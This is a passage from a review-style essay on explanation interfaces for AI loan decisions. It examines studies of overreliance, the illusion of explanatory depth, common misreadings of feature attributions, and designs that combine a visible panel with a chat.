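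All four groups with explanations had a significantly lower RSR than the control group. Accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.059). As the last two columns show, people with the language-model chat ended up matching about 0.8 more pieces of right advice than the control group, but also 0.7 more pieces of wrong advice, so the gain and the loss in accuracy nearly cancelled out. Every group scored below the 70 per cent it would have achieved by accepting every prediction.

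The best result for conversation is the guided chat's RAIR of 0.60, compared with 0.35 without explanations. However, the overall test for RAIR gave p = 0.026, which did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the team had set because it was testing several hypotheses.

The dashboard lowered RSR from 0.57 to 0.29, about three-fifths of the total drop to 0.11. The guided chat's RSR of 0.23 was not significantly lower than the dashboard's, and that chat is close to a menu in dialogue form. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that explanations can make people give up right answers, but weaker evidence that conversation does.

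The language-model chat had a significantly lower RSR than the dashboard, but it differed in more than its wording. He and colleagues added this group in a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, so they did not randomly assign people between it and the other four. Its members opened the global plots 3.6 times on average, compared with 13.5 in the guided chat, and used attributions, counterfactuals and what-if questions more. Some also asked the assistant whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. Any answer would have been a second piece of advice, possibly based on the first.

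Individual RSR scores are also rough. The AI gave wrong advice in only three cases, and a case counted towards RSR only if the participant had started with the right answer. Someone who started with the right answer in just one of those cases could score only 0 or 1. Averaging across each group reduces this problem, but a gap of 0.06 between the dashboard and the guided chat still means little.

### The claim of better understanding

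The hypothesis tests don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the conversational interface led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. Ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two guided chats. Neither did ratings on the one scale where explanations raised trust, which measured how understandable and predictable the system seemed. Kruschel and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence that conversation improves objective understanding and trust.

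He and colleagues also measured what they call objective feature understanding by comparing the three facts that participants said had influenced their own decision with the SHAP ranking of what influenced the model. Participants who used the language-model chat scored significantly worse on this measure than the other three groups that received explanations.

This measure is flawed because it partly reflects whether people agree with the model. Someone who knows that the model relies heavily on credit history, but thinks it shouldn't, will name other facts and get a low score. Scores also correlated with how often people accepted the AI's answer (r = 0.47). The low scores in the language-model group could mean that people had learned less about the model, or that they kept their own reasons while adopting the AI's verdict. Distinguishing these explanations would require asking people directly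 about the model.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that explanations led to overreliance by creating an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand a system better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated the illusion. They asked people how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, then had them write down, step by step, how four of these worked. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures.

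A loan officer who reads explanations of three refusals, each showing that credit history outweighed loan size, may feel that they know how the model decides without having learned how the two factors interact.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, using a model trained on the same public loan data that He and colleagues later used. Participants explored a table of 16 applications in which red and blue shading showed the SHAP value of each fact. They rated their understanding out of 7 at several points. One group worked alone online, and the other had a moderator on a video call.

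| When people rated their understanding | Online (107 people) | With a moderator (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanations | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model decides | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After eight test questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

On average, the online group got 2.66 of the eight questions right and the moderated group got 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Explanations had made the online group feel more knowledgeable, but neither group could predict the model's output well.

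The clearest evidence of an illusion comes from the moderated group, whose ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to write down what they knew, before anyone had told them they were wrong. In the online group, ratings fell significantly only after people saw their test results. That drop is weaker evidence because poor results would lower most people's ratings. The online group also spent only 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 9.8 for the moderated group, and may have put less thought into the writing.

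Chromik and colleagues used a table, so people don't need a conversation to develop the illusion. It is much less certain that the illusion explains the overreliance in the loan experiment. In that experiment, people who felt they understood the important features better did have a lower RSR (r = −0.29). But people who were more inclined to trust automation in general also reported more understanding and had a lower RSR, so that inclination could account for some of the link.

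Another result fits the theory poorly. People with higher scores for *objective* feature understanding also had a lower RSR (r = −0.30), but an illusion should mainly mislead people who know less than they think. The flaw in that measure may explain this, since people who agree with the model will accept more of its advice. The language-model group's results also fit the theory poorly, because it had the lowest RSR but its trust ratings were slightly, though not significantly, lower than those of the other groups with explanations.

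Fatigue is a plausible alternative explanation. The team expected the study to take 30 minutes and paid participants £4, plus 5p for each correct decision. Participants with the language-model chat took about twice as long. By the eighth loan, they may have been accepting the AI's answer just to finish.

Researchers could test whether the illusion causes the overreliance by asking users of each interface to rate their understanding, write down how the model decides, and then rate their understanding again. If the theory is right, ratings should fall most among chat users, and the people whose ratings fall most should have the lowest RSR. A stronger test would give this exercise to a random half of the participants before they judge any loans. If the exercise exposed the illusion but RSR stayed the same, something else would have to explain the overreliance. Researchers would also need to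 check RAIR, because an exercise that made people distrust all advice would raise RSR too.

### A chat that recommended the wrong house

In *To Trust or Not To Trust*, Gupta, Basu and colleagues (2022) varied the interface and the accuracy of its recommendations. They asked 240 people to find a student house in Delft that met a list of requirements, using either a web form or a chat with typed input and suggestion buttons. Only one house met all the requirements. The accurate system recommended that house if the user had entered everything correctly, while the inaccurate one always recommended a wrong house. People could accept the recommendation or look through the full list. Each person did two searches.

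| | Chat, accurate | Web form, accurate | Chat, inaccurate | Web form, inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score, out of 5 | 3.87 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 2.37 |
| Chose the right house | 65% | 63% | 42% | 53% |
| Looked at the full list | 38% | 72% | 65% | 86% |
| Minutes per search | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 5.3 |

People trusted the chat that was always wrong more than the web form that was right. When the system was inaccurate, people using the chat were also less likely to check the full list, which was the only way to find the right house. The difference in correct choices (42 against 53 per cent) could be due to chance, but the difference in checking is much clearer.

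However, the chat users' trust fell by 0.43 points when the advice was bad, and many more of them checked the list. Trust in the web form hardly changed with accuracy.

One reason may be that the "trust score" covers much more than trust. Gupta and colleagues averaged answers to 26 questions in eight categories, and six of those categories, including ease of use and interface quality, also make up their satisfaction score. The results could largely mean that people disliked the web form. The experiment also tested recommendations and did not explain a model, so the behaviour is more relevant to explanation interfaces than the ratings are. People who find a chat pleasant may check less, even when checking is easy.

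### When explanations persuade

In most later studies, explanations made people more likely to accept advice but did not make errors easier to spot. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text from a language model to explanation charts raised people's ratings of their understanding and trust. Those ratings alone don't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) describes a study in which explanations made failing AI systems look more competent. People judged systems that answered questions about pictures, and in some conditions the systems answered wrongly because they lacked colour information. Explanations raised the median rating of these systems' overall competence from 1 to 2, which was still low. The researchers had expected the explanations to expose the weakness.

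In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement came from people following the advice more often, which helps when the AI is usually right but would do harm if it were usually wrong.

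The experiment that introduced RAIR and RSR had a similar result, with explanations affecting RAIR but having no significant effect on RSR, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. Adding similar past applications to a loan system might therefore make users less likely to reject correct advice but more likely to accept wrong advice.

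At least one experiment found the opposite. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images, and explanations shown with confidence scores raised RSR and lowered RAIR. People kept more of their own answers, both right and wrong. Confidence scores might have helped little in the loan experiment, where the AI was highly confident in two of its three errors.

These studies mostly concern explanations shown alongside the advice, so they can't separate the effect of a conversation from that of its content. They make it less surprising, though, that the dashboard alone caused most of the damage in the loan experiment. A fluent chat may add to the problem by making weak reasons sound better or by misstating the results, but researchers have not yet measured these effects separately.

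### Getting people to hold firm

*Cognitive forcing* designs make people think before they accept advice, for instance by asking for their own judgement first. Raees and Papangelis list these designs among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, along with second opinions and designs that change how much effort checking takes. They classify feature-based and example-based explanations as having no effect. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), earlier research found that methods that encourage deliberation can reduce overreliance even though people rate them less favourably. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction could therefore remove a feature that reduces overreliance.

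Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice is not enough by itself to prevent overreliance. Everyone in the loan experiment decided first, including the group whose RSR was 0.11, so the experiment can't show whether RSR would have been even lower without this step. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies also asked people to decide first, usually because the researchers needed the initial answer for their measurements.

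The steered chat also used the person's initial answer in the conversation. It drew on *evaluative AI*, the idea that a system should offer evidence for and against a person's own decision. If someone had named income, for example, the chat offered to show how income affects creditworthiness, and it told them how their three facts featured in the model's explanation. This made no significant difference to trust or reliance. The RSR was 0.26, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary guided chat.

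That was a limited test of evaluative AI, because participants still saw the AI's verdict before the conversation began. The feedback also compared their reasons with the model's. A participant who learned that income ranked low in the model could easily conclude that considering it was a mistake, even when the model was wrong.

Explanations that give the case for and against an answer look more promising. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several ways for a language model to explain its answer to a problem, including a list of the answer's merits and faults. People who were somewhat familiar with a problem but not confident they could solve it performed best with this list and were least likely to trust a wrong answer. A summary of the model's reasoning was the worst explanation for them, but it worked very well for people who already knew how to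 solve the problem. For people with no idea how to solve it, any explanation was better than the answer alone, and the list again helped reduce false trust. A loan officer, too, might benefit from seeing the best argument against a refusal beside the reasons for it.

Letting people check the evidence may also reduce overreliance. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which explanations from language models increased reliance, while sources helped people reject wrong answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, and those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and people who were already sceptical may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

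Higher stakes could reduce overreliance without any change to the interface. Raees and Papangelis note that people are less likely to overrely when a right answer is worth the effort of checking. A loan officer who has to answer for bad decisions has more reason to check than a participant earning 5p for each right answer, so the loan experiment may overstate how much loan officers would overrely. But an officer may also have hundreds of applications to get through, which would make overreliance more likely.

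These experiments study people who make decisions with AI advice. A refused applicant has no decision to revise, so overreliance for them would mean accepting a mistaken refusal as fair. It might still help to ask for their judgement first, for example by having them list the main facts about their finances before they see an explanation. An applicant who has just listed a ten-year credit history with a foreign bank is more likely to object when they read in the explanation that they have no credit history.

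## Questions the displayed explanation cannot answer

An applicant can object to an explanation that says something false, such as that they have no credit history. Mistakes are harder to notice when everything in the explanation is true but the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it. An explanation's *explanatory scope* is the set of conclusions it can support, and people often go beyond it without realising.

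### From "counted against me" to "more would help"

In the loan case, the attribution for the applicant's income of 3,000 a month is −0.05. The applicant might reason like this:

1. My income counted against me.
2. So my income is too low.
3. So a higher income would raise my score.
4. So it would raise my score by about 0.05.

Only the first step is sound. The −0.05 is income's share of the gap between this applicant's score and the average score, so it depends on how the model scores the other applicants. Suppose income affects the score independently of the other features. It adds 0.02 at this applicant's income of 3,000, nothing at 3,500 and 0.05 at 4,000, and it adds an average of 0.07 across all applicants. The attribution is then 0.02 − 0.07 = −0.05. Raising the applicant's income to 3,500 would lower the score from 0.19 to 0.17, while raising it to 4,000 would lift the score to 0.22.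 The attribution could also be −0.05 if the score rose steadily with income.

Such dips occur in models trained on real data. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 whom a credit model would approve only if that income fell by at least 581. Another applicant, who was using 99 per cent of their available credit, would have won approval by cutting this to 66 per cent but not by cutting it to 55 per cent.

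Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this point in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For reasonably flexible models, such as most neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at showing whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. The proof concerns the worst case, and for a linear model the attributions reveal the direction. The applicant's third step may well be right, but they can't tell from the chart and would have to run the model again with a higher income. The third and fourth steps both treat the attribution as if it measured the effect of changing income. Sarpong and Commey (2026) call this confusion a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

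Applicants who make this mistake can waste a lot of effort. Cheon and colleagues built explanations from the four top-scoring SHAP features for people whom a simple model had refused home-equity credit. In 77 per cent of these explanations, the applicant could not win approval by changing any one of the listed features alone. Even a perfect list would not have helped many applicants, because only 41 per cent could win approval by changing just one feature, and 22 per cent could not win it at all.

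To find out how a higher income would change their score, the applicant needs a what-if test or an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows how one applicant's score changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The table follows the classification that Xuan and colleagues used to study these mistakes.

| What the applicant wants to know | Attribution | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
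|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts counted most in this refusal? | Yes | No | No |
| Did my income count for or against me? | Yes | No | No |
| Would a higher income raise my score? | No | No | Yes |
| What could I change to get approved? | No | Yes | Yes, if one change is enough |

### Nine people fill the gaps

For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no formal training in machine learning. The participants studied the case of Alex, whose request for a higher credit limit got a score of 31 when he needed 50. They saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves, one at a time. After two minutes with each, they answered versions of the four questions in the table and explained their reasoning.

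Participants were generally right when the explanation contained the answer. When it didn't, they rarely noticed and instead *confabulated*, making up a plausible rule for how the explanation worked and using it to produce an answer. Four people thought the attribution showed whether a feature's value should be increased or decreased. One noted that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them".

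With the counterfactual, seven people assumed that the features in the smallest set of changes were the ones that had mattered most. All nine tried to judge the importance of features from the ICE curves. One decided that on-time payment "has the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most". But a steep curve shows how much changing the payment rate would affect Alex's score, not how much his current rate had contributed to it. All nine also assumed that Alex's curves would hold for other applicants.

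Xuan and colleagues call these explanations *leaky*, a term they adapt from software engineering. An explanation hides how the software produced it, which causes no problem until someone asks a question whose answer depends on the hidden part.

The interviewers then showed all three explanations together on a dashboard, which contained the answers to all four questions. People tended to stick with the explanation they found most intuitive and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One participant had ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw that the attribution roughly matched this ranking, and concluded that the curves did show importance. Another relied on the curves alone because the increases and decreases in the attribution made no sense to them.

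Finally, participants picked one explanation and asked a chat about it. Like most conversational systems, the chat matched each question to a suitable explanation, but without indicating that the one they had picked couldn't answer it. One participant studying Alex's attribution was shown the ranking for all applicants and found it "very confusing" that the two differed. Another read the attribution and still thought the features in the counterfactual were the important ones.

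The interviews are good evidence of how people reason, but weaker evidence about the two interfaces. Everyone saw the single explanations first, then the dashboard, then the chat, so people came to both interfaces with beliefs they had already formed and defended aloud. Someone who started with the dashboard might have done better. The paper also doesn't report how many misreadings remained after each stage. Asking which three features had the biggest impact may also have encouraged guessing, because the question implies that there is an answer to find.

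A larger experiment suggests that the problem isn't just a product of interviewing. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) gave 200 people statements about four kinds of explanation and let them answer "cannot infer". With counterfactuals, 53 per cent correctly judged a statement that the explanation settled, and 39 per cent recognised one that it left open, the highest share for any of the four kinds. The explanations people understood most easily, such as a bar chart of feature importance, were also among those from which they most often drew unsupported conclusions. People who did so with the bar chart were more confident than people who saw that they couldn't draw a conclusion, so asking users how sure they are won't reveal who has misread it.

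### The Explanation Navigator

Xuan and colleagues took their remedy from research on *refutation texts*, which name a wrong idea, explain why it is wrong and supply the right one. Their Explanation Navigator is a chat that starts with one explanation on the screen and handles each question in four steps. If the applicant is looking at the attribution and asks whether earning more would help, the steps are:

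1. *Identify what the user wants to know.* Here, it is the effect of raising one feature.
2. *Compare this with what the current explanation supports.* The system has a written entry for each explanation method, covering its purpose, how it works and which conclusions it can't support. The attribution's entry rules out predictions about changes.
3. *State the mismatch.* The reply might be, "This chart shows how your current income affected your score. It can't show what would happen if you earned more."
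4. *Supply a complementary explanation.* The system adds an ICE curve for income and explains why it answers the question. The attribution stays visible, so the applicant can compare the two.

If the current explanation answers the question, the system skips the last two steps and uses that explanation to reply. An ordinary chat performs the first step and part of the fourth, which gives the applicant an answer but does not change how they interpret the attribution.

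The Navigator can correct only the mistakes that show up in questions. If an applicant looks at the −0.05, decides that a pay rise would help and closes the window without asking anything, the mistake goes uncorrected. The system can also choose the wrong tool. In a check of 100 questions from the experiment below, the language model picked the right one for 83.

### 316 people, tested without the chat

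The online experiment had six groups of 51 to 54 people. Three groups saw attributions and three saw ICE curves. For each type of explanation, one group had only the chart and a short note on what it showed. A second had a chat that stated mismatches but offered no further explanation (steps 1 to 3), and a third had the full Navigator. People in the chat groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

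The chat then disappeared, and everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants using only the chart. The chart had enough information to answer four of them. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Share of correct answers | Chart only | Mismatch stated | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported questions, attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
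| Unsupported questions, ICE curve | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Supported questions, attribution | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

The full Navigator raised recognition of unsupported questions by 37 percentage points for attributions and 44 for ICE curves. Supplying the complementary explanation accounted for 16 and 26 of those points, respectively, and both gains were statistically significant. On questions the chart could answer, the Navigator groups scored about 13 points higher than the chart-only groups with either type of explanation, but not significantly higher than the groups that were only told about mismatches.

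People's scores on the supported questions went up, so they had not simply started answering "cannot tell" to everything. Doing that would have earned them good scores on the other six questions but ruined their scores on the supported ones.

(The paper's overall accuracies for attributions don't match these figures. Four supported and six unsupported questions at the rates above give about 44 per cent for the chart alone and 72 for the Navigator, where the paper reports 49 and 76. The order of the groups is the same either way.)

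The corrections may not explain all of the chat groups' advantage over the chart-only groups. Xuan and colleagues told the chat groups that their goal was to work out what the explanation could and couldn't show, and suggested questions to help. The chart-only groups got no such practice, though the researchers did tell everyone in the introduction that they would be asked in the quiz whether the chart gave enough information. The chat groups also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. The two chat groups can be compared with each other more fairly, since both had the same instructions and took similar amounts of time.

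Participants did not answer the test questions before using the chat, so the experiment shows that the Navigator groups ended with fewer misreadings but cannot show whether individuals changed their minds. They also took the test within minutes of the conversation, so it could not show whether the effect lasted. In *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students*, a refutation text reduced belief in misconceptions, but the effect disappeared shortly afterwards. Even with the Navigator, people missed more than a third of the unsupported questions. Xuan and colleagues tested only two explanation types in one credit scenario, and measured quiz answers rather than decisions about what to change.

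### Correcting a conclusion or adding an explanation

Menus and chats both mostly respond to questions by adding explanations. An applicant who opens the attribution and then clicks on "What would have to change?" learns that a credit history would win approval. They may still believe that a higher income is bound to raise their score, because the counterfactual doesn't contradict this. A chat that answers the same question in words can leave the same belief uncorrected. To correct it, either design has to refer back to the attribution and explain that it doesn't support this belief.

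The experiment doesn't fully establish that this reference back is necessary. Adding a second explanation to a stated mismatch helped, but no group got the second explanation without the mismatch. Xuan and colleagues left out such a group because the interviews had already covered ordinary chat, so this part of the argument relies on interviews with nine people.

Research mostly supports refutation texts. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues combined 76 studies in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (2025) and found a consistent advantage over texts that don't refute anything. But in *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, medical students improved about as much with standard texts as with refutation texts, possibly because both gave the right answer and explained it.

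### Could a panel print the correction?

Refutation texts are written passages that work without a conversation, so a panel could print a similar passage under each chart. It could reuse the line in the Navigator's written entry for attributions that the chart "does not predict what happens if you change your factors". A button below that line could open the ICE curve for income.

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) argues against relying on disclaimers about what an explanation leaves out, because there is far too much to list and a long list could overwhelm people or put them off. It proposes pairing explanations that cover each other's gaps, such as an attribution with a counterfactual. However, the dashboard in the later interviews contained that pair, and people still misread both.

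A panel needs to address only the conclusions that people tend to draw, which weakens the objection to long lists. In the interviews, the same few conclusions came up repeatedly. Two sentences under an attribution could cover the most common ones by explaining that the attribution can't show whether raising a value would help or what matters for other applicants. Printed text would also reach people who never ask a question, whom the Navigator misses.

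A disclaimer alone may still disappoint users. In the experiment, people told only about the attribution's limits rated it as less detailed than people who had just the chart, while ratings did not drop this way with the full Navigator. This is a reason to put the button next to the warning. The main drawback of printed text is that people can skip it, and it can't be matched to each reader's mistake. The panel could instead include a question such as "Would a higher income raise your score?", with "can't tell from this chart" as one of the answers, and then show the correction that fits the reply.

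The experiment doesn't test any of this. The note in the chart-only groups described what the chart showed but didn't warn readers about what it couldn't show, so the results compare correction in a chat with no correction. They are good evidence for the content of the Navigator's replies, but they don't show that the content has to be delivered in a conversation. A direct test would give one group the printed correction with a button, another the Navigator, and a third a chat that only supplies the next explanation. All three would need the same instructions and amount of time, and a second test a week or so later would show whether the correction lasts.

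## Interfaces that combine a visible panel with conversation

The Explanation Navigator keeps a chart on the screen while a chat corrects misreadings of it. Users often ask for this kind of combination. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* reports interviews with three people who had used both a chat and a dashboard to examine a heart-disease model. One wanted the chat inside the dashboard, another wanted parts of the dashboard inside the chat, and the third saw a place for both. Krjutškov and colleagues got similar suggestions in a test with three energy experts, although all three found the chat easier to use than the dashboard.

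Asking for both in an interview costs nothing, however, and a combined tool can be harder to learn than either of its parts.

### Four combinations

| Combination | What stays visible | What the user can do without typing | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons inside the chat | The latest reply and its controls | Pick a question, move a slider, choose a value from a list | Having to word every question |
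| A persistent chart beside the chat | The chart and the applicant's facts | Read, compare and sometimes change values | Earlier answers scrolling out of sight |
| A chat that operates the panel | The whole panel, updated after each request | Everything the panel allows | Having to find the right tab or control |
| A panel the system rearranges | The panel, with some items moved, marked or hidden | Choose among the items and undo the changes | A crowded display |

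A chat can include more elaborate controls than buttons. For example, if a reply gives the score for a loan of 100,000, the amount can be a drop-down list, and choosing 80,000 reruns the model. This saves typing, but the reply still scrolls out of view as the conversation continues.

A chart that stays on screen avoids that problem. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) describes a system that predicts a patient's risk of heart disease. One screen shows the patient's information, the risk score, charts with adjustable values and a chat.

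When a chat operates the panel, a typed request has the same effect as a series of clicks. The applicant could type "try 100,000" and watch the loan box and the score change.

A panel that automatically hides items is riskier for explanations than for shopping. Hiding films that start too late does no harm, but if the panel hides facts an applicant can't change, it might hide one they would have disputed. An explanation panel should therefore keep all the facts visible and only reorder or highlight them.

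### How people divide their actions

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 students 16 tasks on a website for managing posts and users. One group had only the website. Another also had a chat assistant that could do the tasks, and a third had the same assistant and was told to rely on it as much as possible. After each successful request to the assistant, the site opened the page that showed the result.

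| Average per task | Website only | Website and chat | Told to prefer the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 10.0 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Page changes | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Scrolls | 10.5 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Seconds | 48.2 | 51.9 | 46.6 |

People who could choose which interface to use made about a fifth fewer clicks than those with only the website (p = 0.047), but neither group with the chat was significantly faster. The team interprets the fewer clicks as less effort, which is only partly convincing because the counts leave out typing.

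A typical participant with access to the chat sent about one message for every three tasks. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in chat use, while the type of task had no significant effect. Even in the group told to prefer the chat, some participants hardly used it. Every important explanation should therefore be available through both the panel and the chat, because designers can't assume that users will click for simple requests and type for complicated ones.

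In *MAESTRO*, Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested a cinema-booking system with a panel that adapts to the conversation. If someone asks for a children's film, preferably a short one, the panel adds ratings and running times, hides unsuitable films, sorts the rest by length and highlights the shortest. A "Show All" button restores the hidden films. They compared this system with an ordinary chat that had booking controls in the message stream. All 33 participants used each system twice, once by typing and once by voice.

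Bookings made with MAESTRO broke fewer firm requirements (p = 0.047), and people made fewer unsuitable choices along the way (p = 0.008). The second result is more convincing because the team tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. Success rates and completion times did not differ significantly, but 26 of the 33 participants ranked a version of MAESTRO first.

MAESTRO made three changes at once. It kept the panel beside the chat, adapted the panel to people's preferences, and advised them which step to return to when they got stuck. Many participants praised the side-by-side layout, which they might have liked even without the adaptation. The system also sent about 20 more messages per task, and when people used voice, they reported more burden with it than with the ordinary chat.

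The evidence for controls inside a chat is weaker. In *Mixed-Modality Interaction in Conversational Recommender Systems*, Ma, Kleemann and Ziegler (2021) showed 54 people two videos of a chatbot helping someone choose a bicycle. The customer only typed in one video, but also used buttons, checkboxes, sliders and drop-down lists in the other. Viewers rated the version with these controls as less frustrating, but the other 14 ratings did not differ significantly, and one significant result in 15 could easily be chance.

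The viewers later rated each type of control separately and liked buttons, checkboxes and sliders more than typing (4.22 against 3.61 out of 5), but they were only imagining using the chatbot. Ma, Kleemann and Ziegler also cite an experiment with a working music chatbot, in which people used buttons most, followed by rating buttons, typing and voice.

### When the panel explains an AI

Unlike those three experiments, Bhattacharya and colleagues' study tested explanations of a model's predictions, with 34 people who had no technical knowledge of AI. Between 82 and 94 per cent completed each of three tasks, such as finding out how a patient could lower their risk.

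Thirteen of the 20 people who had used AI chatbots before opened the charts to check the chat's advice, compared with four of the 14 newcomers. With groups this small, the difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.08 on an exact test). If it is real, the newcomers, who were less aware that chatbots make mistakes, were also less likely to use the panel to catch them.

Only four of the 34 participants clicked on a suggested opening question, although people in an earlier test had asked for such questions. The participants may not have needed the suggestions, because the study began with a tutorial and the tasks specified what to find out. Everyone used the combined interface, so the results can't show what the charts or the chat contributed.

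The heart-disease comparison in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* suggests that a combined interface could use the chat to select the right chart and the panel to identify the model that made the prediction. Participants had to name the feature that mattered most for one patient. With the chat, four of five gave the right kind of answer. With the dashboard, which put the patient's chart next to one for the whole model, all five instead named the feature that mattered most across all patients. One person thought that Gemini, the language model running the chat, was making the medical predictions.

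*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) reports that people rated language-model explanations of an automated planner more highly than a baseline interface. People given the explanations showed only a trend towards reaching an acceptable plan in fewer steps. Those who used the explanations more did better, but this may be because motivated participants both use explanations more and perform better.

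*The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (2023) examined a publicly deployed chatbot's "Why This Message" window with users. They mainly wanted the window when a message made no sense, and opening it interrupted the conversation. This is a reason to keep explanations beside the chat instead, though it doesn't show how often people would look at them there.

### Panels that a language model builds

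A language model can also write a new panel for each question. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model turn requests into small interactive web pages. On 100 requests written by a language model, people preferred the pages to a text chat 84 per cent of the time when the same model wrote both. On 380 requests that participants supplied themselves, which are a better guide to ordinary use, participants preferred the pages 51 per cent of the time and the chat 41 per cent.

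In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) also compared generated pages with pages that hired web developers made for the same requests. Raters preferred the developers' pages in 50 per cent of comparisons and the generated ones in 35 per cent. They saw finished pages, so their ratings did not account for the minute or two that generation often took. *AlignUI* (2026) reports that a language model produced interfaces closer to what users wanted when it could consult 720 preferences collected from 50 people.

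These studies measured preferences and did not test whether anyone understood a model's prediction. Preferences could be misleading here. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 86.5 per cent of the people who commented on credibility favoured the generated page, often because of its polished layout. The team warns that this polish could make people trust false information.

A bank knows in advance which five or so explanations it can compute, so it has little reason to generate a new panel for each applicant. Designers can build and test a panel for each explanation once, then let the language model choose which one to open. Generating a panel makes more sense for comparisons that nobody anticipated, as long as ordinary code supplies the numbers.

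### A combined design for the refused loan

In the following design, the applicant sees a panel on the left and a chat on the right. Each design choice is based on a finding from another system, but nobody has tested these choices together.

On the first screen, the panel shows the refusal, the facts the model used and one chart, headed "Which facts counted most in your refusal?" The other explanations' headings, also worded as questions, stay visible below the chart, with a link for correcting a fact or challenging the decision. Only one chart is open because most people in the ConvXAI study found its panel overwhelming. The headings stay visible because people who knew less about AI had more trouble learning what the study's chat could answer.

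The chart covers only this application, to avoid the confusion that the heart-disease dashboard caused. A note beside it reads, "The bank's lending model made this decision. The assistant only looks up explanations." The note addresses the other confusion in that study, about which model was which.

Under the chart are two small buttons labeled "What would have to change?" and "What if I borrowed less?" The attributions in the chart don't answer either question, and an unobtrusive button does little harm if the applicant doesn't want it. The buttons are under the chart because so few people in the *Show Me How* experiment clicked on suggestions for opening a chat. When the applicant clicks the first button, the panel adds the counterfactual that the model would have approved the same application with a credit history on file. The chat records the click because two of the three people interviewed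 about the heart-disease tools wanted a list of their earlier questions.

The applicant can't build a credit history quickly, so they type "what if i borrow 100k and my pay goes up to 4000". The system enters both values in the panel, marks them as changed and shows four scores together. Approval still requires a score of 0.50.

| | Loan of 140,000 | Loan of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 3,000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
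| Income of 4,000 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The panel shows the result, following the example of Dizon and colleagues, whose website let people check what the assistant had done. The table also means the applicant doesn't have to remember four separate replies. A template produces the sentence "With a loan of 100,000 and an income of 4,000, the score would be 0.30." The heart-disease chat also used templates and never sent results back to the language model, so the model couldn't misstate them. A button marked "Back to my application" restores the original values, a feature that one participant in the heart-disease study wanted in the dashboard.

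Next, the applicant types, "How often is it wrong about people like me?" The bank's system has no error figures for groups of applicants, so it replies, "I can't tell you that. You can ask the bank to review your decision," and links to the review form. The designer has to test specifically how the system handles questions it can't answer. The heart-disease team gave six language models 25 requests that the team's system didn't support, and the models responded correctly to between 64 and 92 per cent of them. Some treated questions about a patient's treatment as requests for data.

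Finally, the applicant clicks the first entry in the chat record and asks, "My income counted against me, so a raise would help?" The panel brings back the original chart and values, much as scrolling through the chat in MAESTRO brings back earlier states of its panel. The system explains that this chart can't show the effect of a raise and adds the income curve beside it. The curve shows that a small raise would lower the score and a larger one would increase it. The system gives both the correction and the curve because Xuan and colleagues found that people recognised more unsupported conclusions with both than with the correction alone.

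### What the combination costs

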